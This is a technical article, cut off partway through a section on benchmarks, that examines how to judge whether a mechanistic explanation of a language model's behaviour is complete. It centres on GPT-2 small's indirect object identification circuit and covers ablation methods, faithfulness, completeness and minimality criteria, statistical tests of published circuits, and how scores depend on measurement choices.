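# Standards for when a mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behavior is complete

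## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how it can fall short

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. That computation comes from training, which adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters until its outputs are good. Because nobody designed the computation, researchers have to work backwards from the trained network to learn how it produces those outputs. The resulting mechanistic explanation is a claim that certain internal parts produce a certain behavior, with a description of what each part does.

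Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of explaining a network into taking it apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Testing is hard because an explanation that mentions a few dozen parts can fit every observation made so far and still omit half the mechanism, or identify the right parts but misdescribe what they do. Researchers have proposed many tests to catch these errors but have not settled on any of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, complain that different methods use incompatible metrics, which makes their results hard to compare.

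*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation that comes up often in this literature. It covers how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). According to the paper, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The paper traces this to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass on this signal, which steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output.

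### A transformer as a graph of parts

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are most current language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running list, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. In symbols,

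$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention has written to it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization.) Since layers only ever add, the final stream is the original token embedding plus a sum of contributions, one from each component. That is why it makes sense to speak of what a single component contributes.

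An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head reads from the stream at some tokens, the ones it "attends to", and writes to the stream at another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. The other kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting values, which are the layer's neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The intermediate values are called activations, and they change with every input, while the parameters stay fixed.

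All of this forms a computational graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that, according to the explanation, produces the behavior. Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. Wang and colleagues treated each attention head at each token position as a separate node, and their circuit includes 1.1% of these nodes.

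Attention heads and neurons are convenient units, but they may be the wrong ones. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and that attention heads have the same problem. Many researchers therefore work with features instead, which are directions or other geometric structures in activation space that correspond to a concept and that change the model's behavior when altered. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, ideally with one concept per direction. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features it extracts may be illusory or play no causal role in the model. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict the output of a component, usually an MLP layer, from its input. Substituting the transcoder for that component gives a replacement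 model, in which researchers can trace connections between features.

### Measuring a behavior and removing a part

A behavior is a model's outputs on a stated set of inputs, summarized by a stated metric. For IOI, Wang and colleagues generated the inputs by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

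Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A probability of 0.49 costs 0.71 (in natural logarithms), and certainty costs nothing. KL divergence compares two whole distributions, $P$ from the intact model and $Q$ from an altered one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

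The sum runs over the vocabulary and comes to zero only if the distributions agree on every token.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference for most purposes, because the effects of components that push both names up cancel out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also prefer it, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. But the logit difference compares only the two names, so it could stay the same even if an altered model ranked "the" above both. Loss has a different weakness. It compares the altered model with the text, not with the original model, so a circuit can have the same average loss as the original while making errors on different sentences than the original does.

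To test whether a part of a network matters, researchers remove it and measure the network's behavior again. The rest of the network still requires an input from that part, so removing it means replacing its activation with something else. This replacement is called ablation, and there are three common kinds.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference set, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so an ablated head could still signal that a name belonged in the gap, but not which one.

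Resampling ablation replaces a part's activation with the one it had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations from the second sentence into the first disturbs the information about the landmark but preserves the language and the type of sentence. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, consider mean and resampling ablation more principled because both keep the model closer to its usual activations.

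Mean ablation and resampling are still not interchangeable. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) stresses that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many separate substitutions. Suppose a head writes +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest. Its mean is 0, a value it never produces, and nobody knows in advance how the later layers will respond to that value.

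### Four claims in one explanation

A mechanistic explanation of a network's behavior involves four claims: that the named parts are enough to produce the behavior, that nothing else in the network matters to it, that each part works as described, and that all this holds on the stated inputs. Any of these claims can be false even when the explanation is plausible.

A mechanistic explanation can be insufficient because it names a component that cannot produce the behavior alone. Given the sequence A B C A B, for example, a language model will often predict C. The usual explanation is an induction head, an attention head that looks back to whatever followed the earlier B and copies it. Barez and colleagues point out that this head can locate C only because a head in an earlier layer has already written, at C's position, that the preceding token was B. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the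 two heads together are sufficient.

The IOI circuit has a similar gap. All 26 of its members are attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in all their experiments. Knocking out any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The claim that 26 heads perform IOI is therefore false as it stands, because the heads rely on MLP layers whose contribution the explanation does not describe.

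A common experiment can restore a model's answer without revealing the full circuit that computes it. A researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from a clean run, and checks whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head carries "Nobel" forward and a neuron combines it with "Peace". Pasting in the neuron's clean value restores the answer, but that value already includes the head's work. The experiment therefore shows that the neuron carries the answer, but not which inputs the neuron needs to compute it.

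The claim that nothing else matters is stronger, and when it fails, the cause is usually redundancy. Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, expecting the behavior to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which do not normally move the name, had taken over. An explanation that left out these backup heads could include enough parts to do the task and still mislead anyone who used it to switch the behavior off. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this redundancy to an OR gate, where either input is enough, so losing one changes nothing. Real backups usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure from *The Hydra Effect* of about 70% compensation for a lost component, which means that ablating the component reveals only some 30% of what it was contributing. It is debatable whether an explanation should include parts that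 are idle in normal operation, and Heimersheim and Nanda concede that backups fit badly with the usual notion of a circuit.

An explanation can identify the right parts but describe them incorrectly. Two heads in the IOI circuit supply a pointer to where the subject first appeared. They also behave as induction heads on random repeated text, so someone who knew only that label would write that they copy the next token. Wang and colleagues found the heads' role in the circuit by replacing their output, and that of the Duplicate Token Heads, with output from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads directly did. Changing the names while keeping the positions produced less than 8% of that drop. An experiment that only removed heads would not have exposed the wrong description, since the heads matter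 under either one.

Finally, an explanation can fail to cover some inputs. GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object in 99.3% of the template sentences. But when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object's name ("Mary had a good day"), so that both names occur twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The idea for this test came from the circuit's account of how the model detects duplicate names. However, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that never arises in the original sentences and that the explanation does not cover.

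A circuit found on one version of a task can also match the model poorly on another version. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares small circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), each with 5% of GPT-2's edges, by their faithfulness. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model when everything outside the circuit is ablated (higher is better). A circuit found on plain two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.41 on a variant with filler, where the variant's own circuit scored 0.18. The two-person circuit scored −0.62 on three-person sentences, but the circuit found on those sentences scored −0.85, so poor transfer cannot fully explain the low score.

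### What completeness means

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much an explanation must include. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, one camp wants as much relevant detail as possible. By that standard, Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse is only a "mechanism sketch", because it includes channels in the cell membrane but not the molecular workings that open and close them. Critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that completeness is relative to the phenomenon, and that more detail helps only if it is relevant to that phenomenon. As Krickel, de Bruin and Douw explain in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, the phenomenon on this view is a contrast: why P rather than P*? To explain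 why a neuron's impulse peaks at 30 millivolts and no higher, one compares its mechanism with the most similar mechanism that would peak higher, and keeps only the differences that all higher-peaking mechanisms share. The IOI study fits this pattern fairly well. Its logit difference sets the contrast as "Mary" rather than "John", so the explanation need not cover why the model expects a name in the first place. This standard provides no way to show that nothing relevant is missing, a gap that Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, had already found in the accounts of the time.

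### Which tests check which claims

Interpretability researchers have tried to fill that gap with measurements, but they don't all use "completeness" in the same sense. Barez and colleagues use it for the share of a behavior that the identified parts account for, which is closer to sufficiency than to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion.

| Family of tests | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness scores | The named parts suffice |
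| Completeness criterion | Nothing else matters, even after damage to the circuit |
| Minimality | No named part is idle |
| Causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the hypothesis treats as equivalent | The named parts suffice, and the information they carry is what the description says |
| Interchange interventions | Each part does what the description says |
| Loss recovered by a replacement model | The substituted parts suffice to reproduce the model's performance |
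| Description length, the bits needed for the explanation and for whatever it leaves over | How much remains unexplained, and at what cost in complexity |
| Proofs | A guaranteed level of performance across all the stated inputs |

Minimality guards against unnecessary components in a circuit, which none of the four claims rules out. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that much of the literature never claims to have found the smallest circuit. Every family except proofs works from a sample of prompts, so a good score supports the explanation only on prompts like those in the sample. To claim more, a researcher has to vary the prompts and run the test again.

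## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of a circuit

Wang and colleagues introduced faithfulness, completeness and minimality in 2022 to check their IOI circuit, and later circuit studies still use versions of all three. Each criterion compares values of one metric, $F$, which for IOI is the average logit difference. Let $M$ be the model and $C$ the circuit. To get $F(C)$, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the IOI sentences through what remains and averages the results. Also ablating a set $K$ of the circuit's parts gives $F(C \setminus K)$. Ablating only $K$ from the full model gives $F(M \setminus K)$.

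Faithfulness requires the circuit to score about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \ \text{is small}$$

The completeness criterion requires the two to stay close when both suffer the same damage:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Wang and colleagues call this difference the incompleteness score. When $K$ is empty, it equals the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit also fails the completeness test.

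Minimality requires every part $v$ of the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each $v$ there must be some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{is large}$$

Researchers can choose $K$ because some parts have backups, and removing such a part may change nothing unless its backup is removed first. Without the minimality criterion, the entire model would pass as a circuit, since its faithfulness and completeness gaps would both be exactly zero. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for "small" or "large", so a score means little without something to compare it with.

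### Two copies of the same bit

Suppose a network reads a bit $b$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy the bit, and the output is max(A, B), which always equals $b$. A researcher who has found only A proposes {A} as the circuit.

How faithful {A} is depends on what replaces B. If B becomes zero, the output is max($b$, 0), which is still $b$, and the circuit is right every time. If the researcher resamples B instead, B holds the bit from some other input. The output is still right whenever $b$ is 1. When $b$ is 0, it is right only if the other bit also happens to be 0, so accuracy drops to 75%. (Mean ablation would set B to 0.5. For $b = 0$ the output would then be 0.5, which is neither answer.)

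Now take A away from both the circuit and the model. The model still has B, but the circuit has nothing left.

| Accuracy | Zero ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit {A} | 100% | 75% |
| Model without A | 100% | 75% |
| Circuit without A | 50% | 50% |

Under zero ablation, the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful but misses the completeness criterion by 50 percentage points. Under resampling, it misses by 25. The circuit {A, B} meets the criterion. It also counts as minimal because, although removing A alone has no effect under zero ablation, removing A after removing $K$ = {B} lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Wang and colleagues motivate their completeness criterion with the same structure, two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR.

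### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit fall into seven groups. Three Duplicate Token Heads detect the repeated name, and four Induction Heads detect it by another route, with help from two Previous Token Heads. The circuit also has four S-Inhibition Heads and three Name Mover Heads. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. The largest group is the eight Backup Name Mover Heads, but Wang and colleagues admit that its cutoff was arbitrary, and only four of its members closely resemble Name Movers.

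The circuit was fairly faithful. Under the particular mean ablation the study used, its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the behavior.

Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled $K$ by drawing random sets, removing whole groups such as all the Name Movers, and running a greedy search that repeatedly picked ten random heads and removed the one that mattered most. The random sets and the groups gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. One of these sets contained two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head, a mixture with no obvious meaning. Since the criterion covers every $K$, the circuit fails it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not pass their hardest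 tests.

Every head passed the minimality test, but some barely did. Two Backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's total, and only after the Name Movers and Negative heads had been removed. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. For example, once two of the Name Movers had been removed, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

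A naive circuit used for comparison has 13 heads, with no Backup or Negative heads and fewer Induction and Duplicate Token Heads than the full circuit. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have preferred the naive circuit. Removing heads at random or by group quickly showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits and so could not distinguish them.

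### Circuits that pass or fail for the wrong reasons

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post by Niels and Iván, describes several networks that are small enough to check by hand and on which the formulas give strange results. In one, node A does a task perfectly, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1. The network adds the outputs of all three nodes, so the constants cancel.

Under zero ablation, the circuit {A, +1} is always off by one and scores 0, so it is unfaithful and therefore incomplete. Deleting the +1 makes it complete, since the remaining circuit {A} is always correct and passes the completeness criterion. The full network {A, +1, −1} counts as minimal because removing either constant makes the output wrong, even though {A} alone gives the correct output. If the researcher treats the two constants as a single node that outputs zero, the same network is no longer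 minimal, because removing that node doesn't change the output.

This problem arises partly from zero ablation. Resampling a constant returns the same constant, so {A, +1} would work perfectly under resampling. But the problem would return if two nodes wrote a varying quantity and its negative, because resampling only one of them would stop them from cancelling. GPT-2's Negative heads partly cancel its Name Movers, so this kind of structure does occur in real models.

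Niels and Iván's more basic complaint is that the completeness criterion only involves removing parts. To find out whether a circuit is missing something, most people would try adding parts to see if it improved.

### The search for a smallest circuit

One response to the cancelling constants is to test groups of parts as well as single parts, and to keep going until no smaller circuit works. But GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, too many to test, and each additional head doubles that number.

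Trimming a circuit one part at a time is much cheaper, but it can stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six nodes by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The nodes are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

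The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the right output, and removing any one of its nodes breaks it, so trimming one node at a time stops there. Hadad and colleagues call this circuit locally minimal. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is enough by itself. A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any set of its nodes, whatever the size, breaks it. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, but the smallest working circuit is $\{v_1\}$.

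This small network shows why the general search is hard. The circuits $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_1\}$ have no node in common, so removing nodes from one cannot produce the other. A search also cannot rule out nearby circuits when one fails, because $\{v_1, v_2\}$ gives wrong answers even though the circuit one node smaller and the circuit one node larger both work. Without further knowledge of the network, a search that tests one subset at a time may have to test nearly all of them.

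Adolfi and colleagues, whose work Hadad and colleagues extend, introduced a weaker standard called *quasi-minimality*, which requires only that a faithful circuit contain at least one part it cannot lose without becoming unfaithful. The full model is faithful and the empty one is not, so if the parts are removed in a fixed order, some single removal must make the circuit unfaithful. Binary search finds that removal in about eight tests for 144 heads. Local minimality takes up to the order of 20,000 tests, because the number grows with the square of the number of parts. However, the quicker method guarantees very little. In the XOR network, $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ is quasi-minimal because it cannot lose $v_1$, even though its four other nodes are unnecessary.

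### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The direction of an intervention also affects which parts researchers find. *Noising* starts from an ordinary run and swaps in activations from a corrupted prompt. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores the ordinary activations. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out what each method finds in three idealized cases: an AND gate, which responds only if all its inputs are present; an OR gate, which responds if any input is present; and an ADDER, which sums its inputs' separate effects.

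A greedy search that uses noising on an OR gate with inputs A and B keeps only the input it corrupts last. If it corrupts A first, the output doesn't change, because B still works, so the search discards A and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting B then changes the output, so the search keeps B. Denoising has the same problem with an AND gate, where restoring one input has no effect until the other is restored too. Faster methods, which estimate each connection's effect from gradients, can miss every input of such a gate.

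| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Needed for faithfulness | Needed for removal to do full damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | One or none | All inputs | One input |
| OR | One or none | All inputs | One input | All inputs |
| ADDER | All inputs | All inputs | All inputs | All inputs |

Chen and colleagues label the last column "completeness" and use it to report how far the behavior falls when they delete the circuit from the model. This differs from Wang and colleagues' criterion and takes much less compute than searching over every $K$, but a circuit that doesn't work can still score well. For example, a circuit with only one input of an AND gate can pass, because cutting that input disables the gate, even though the input could never operate the gate alone. The removal score therefore needs to be paired with a faithfulness score.

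*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports both scores for a small language model trained on children's stories, with at most eight neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when all the other neurons are set to zero. When those 11 are set to zero instead, the model keeps 20%, so some of the behavior evidently has another source. Here too, "completeness" means the share that remains after the circuit is removed, and its ideal value is 0.

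Since most circuit searches use noising, Chen and colleagues expected published methods to miss parts of OR gates. They tested three search methods on GPT-2 small, running each with noising, denoising and both combined, on IOI and two other tasks. At equal size, the combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful, but removing the combined circuits did more damage. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With one method, 5,000-edge noising circuits for IOI differed from each other by an average of about 510 more edges than combined circuits did. One would expect this if the noising search picks one input of each OR gate more or less at random.

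The gates also fit what was known about the IOI heads. OR gates almost always took their inputs from heads with the same function, such as backups for one another, while AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. But Chen and colleagues count an edge as part of an AND gate if noising finds it and denoising doesn't, so some ADDER edges are mislabeled if the noising circuit is simply larger. To avoid this, they gave both circuits the same number of edges, but they assumed, and did not measure, that the sizes should match.

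### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score like 87% is hard to judge because there is no agreed standard for what counts as a small gap. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the open-ended scores with statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails, including three strict ones.

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. Shi and colleagues allow a deviation of 10 percentage points from an even split.
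- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To obtain irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then deleted one of the new edges. A real edge has to have a larger effect than 90% of these.

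The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights encode a hand-written program, so the right circuit was known in advance, and both passed every test. An induction circuit from a small transformer passed independence and minimality. A circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation, also from a small transformer, passed only minimality. The remaining two, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. They were the IOI circuit and a "Greater-Than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

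The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed the minimality test by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the first and about half of those in the second with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't strictly contradict Wang and colleagues, who found every head in the IOI circuit necessary, because they tested heads rather than edges and could remove a head's backups before testing it. Shi and colleagues remove each edge from an otherwise complete circuit, so an edge with a working backup looks useless. In the max(A, B) network under zero ablation, the circuit {A, B} would pass Wang and colleagues' test but fail Shi and colleagues' test.

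The strict tests also have limitations. The equivalence test would pass a circuit that made large errors equally often in both directions, but fail one that scored slightly below the model on every input. Passing a test means only that the data did not reveal a defect. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

The GPT-2 circuits did better on Shi and colleagues' looser tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, so the original researchers had clearly found something real. The removal results were more confusing. When the replacement activations came from similar sentences, removing either circuit did *more* harm than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal cannot establish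 a circuit's quality on its own. This is also a reason not to rely on the removal scores for the previous section's gates without other evidence.

### A circuit with no necessary reader

All of these circuits come from small models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a much larger one in Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters and 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt lists up to twelve short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model has to label a new sentence. According to the paper, heads in the middle layers record at each label what class of sentence came before it. About ninety "reader" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Two dozen "brake" heads suppress whichever label came last, which keeps the model from repeating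 it.

Gao and Gao measured the behavior by a margin, the natural-log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. To test whether their heads suffice, they kept 79 of them and replaced the outputs of all the other heads in the model with their outputs on another prompt. The circuit kept 0.67 nats of the model's 1.14-nat margin when the labels were rare words, and 0.27 of 0.55 nats when they were symbols like "foo". Random sets of about the same number of heads kept almost none of the margin.

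This supports only part of the explanation. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Everything that stores the labels at earlier positions ran as usual, so the experiment tests how the model retrieves the labels but not how it stores them. The result also depended on the replacement values. When these were averages taken over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones.

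With 110 more heads, 189 in all, the circuit's margin exceeded the intact model's by 1.26 nats for rare words and 0.89 for symbols. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. However, Wang and colleagues' faithfulness formula penalizes an overshoot as much as a shortfall. By that measure, the extra heads made the circuit less faithful on symbol labels, where the gap grew from 0.28 nats with 79 heads to 0.89 with 189. The larger circuit probably overshoots because the test removes the late heads still outside it, many of which reduce the margin.

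This circuit differs most from the older ones in minimality. Knocking out twenty readers together worsened performance by 0.74 nats, while knocking out twenty random heads from the same layers had no effect. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09 nats. The readers behave like an ADDER gate with dozens of tiny inputs, so a search that tests heads one at a time could easily discard most of them. The same thing happened in Llama-3.2-3B, where 271 of the 288 heads that Gao and Gao tested individually moved the margin by no more than 0.03 nats, yet removing the top 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90.

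Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited output of each head. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so reaching 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. But their follow-up shows that limited output can't be the whole reason. Knocking out 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin on rare words by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of the loss. The missing readers must have carried information that the remaining three lacked. A reader might still count as necessary under Wang and colleagues' version of minimality, which allows other readers to be removed first, but Gao and Gao did not run that test.

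## How much a circuit's score depends on the way it is measured

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit came from one of many possible procedures. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages, left each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the explanation gives it a role, and divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues compared seven published analyses and found that no two used the same procedure. They then re-scored three published circuits under different procedures.

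### The choices behind one number

For IOI, every choice they varied moved the score.

| Choice | Original setting | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Mean over reference sentences | Resampling lowers the score |
| Reference set for the mean | About seven sentences per template | More sentences raise it |
| What to ablate | Nodes | Ablating edges raises it substantially |
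| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | Ablating at every position lowers it |
| Averaging | Average first, then divide | Dividing first raises it substantially |
| Order of the names | Both orders mixed | Sentences that name the giver first score higher |

Ablating a node changes its input to every later component, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges, and that the test should follow the token positions the circuit specifies. Tested this way with mean ablation, the IOI circuit has a median score well over 100%, meaning that its output favors the right name over the wrong one by a larger margin than the full model's does.

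The method of averaging matters because the model barely prefers one answer over the other on some sentences. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. In the real data, a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

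Scores also depend on what counts as zero. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with the model directly, but many later studies first subtract what is left when everything is ablated, written $\varnothing$:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

If a model has a logit difference of 3.5 and its circuit has 3.0, the circuit's score still depends on the fully ablated model, because the score is the share of the gap between the ablated and full models that the circuit recovers. The circuit gets 86% if the ablated model's logit difference is 0, 75% if it is 1.5 (still favoring the right answer), and 93% if it is −3.5 (favoring the wrong one). This ratio has no upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 (348%) for a circuit of learned features in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 (7%)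 for one in a Gemma model.

Some of these choices change the task itself. One of the re-scored circuits recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model leaves it guessing, at about 33% accuracy. Resampling brings in activations from an athlete in a different sport, so the model names that sport and accuracy drops to 0%, for the circuit as well as for the ablated model. (The circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate where the recall happens, so this doesn't refute them.)

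Miller and colleagues found the same dependence in a tiny transformer compiled from a hand-written program, where one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every input. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling, which the searches used or approximated.

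The paper concludes that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit unless the ablation is also specified. This is a reasonable defense of using different replacement values, since zero ablation tests what makes GPT-2 output a name at all, while mean ablation tests how it picks between two names. It is much harder to argue that changing the order of averaging or the number of reference sentences also changes the task, so the differences in score that come from those choices look arbitrary.

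### The least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They point out that a replacement deletes the component's information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a head's output is resampled from a sentence about Gary, later layers may receive information about Gary as well as losing the information about Mary.

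Optimal ablation replaces component $A$ with the constant that keeps the output closest to the original:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model run on input $x$ with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member. This proof covers zero ablation, mean ablation and ordinary resampling.

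For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, ablation with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. They also searched for the best IOI circuits with 1,000 edges and found that KL divergence from the full model was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resampling.

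Published circuits look better under optimal ablation. Compared with the hand-built IOI circuit, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less divergence, while under the other ablations even smaller circuits had 84 to 85% less. Li and Janson count this in favor of optimal ablation, since people who understood the mechanism built the IOI circuit. But their argument depends on the hand-built circuit being close to right, and that circuit failed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

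Optimal ablation is also lenient by design. In the max(A, B) network from the previous section, the best constant for B is 0, so the incomplete circuit {A} gets the same perfect score as under zero ablation. The constants can also supply anything common to all the prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next. A high score therefore shows that the circuit can handle what varies between prompts when the constants are chosen to help it.

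### Scores across circuit sizes

Size is another choice, since a larger circuit usually finds it easier to be faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, take the choice away from the researcher. A method ranks the model's edges by importance, and the benchmark cuts the ranking at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of all edges. It then measures $f$ at each size $k$, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a fixed partner prompt. Two numbers summarize the curve:

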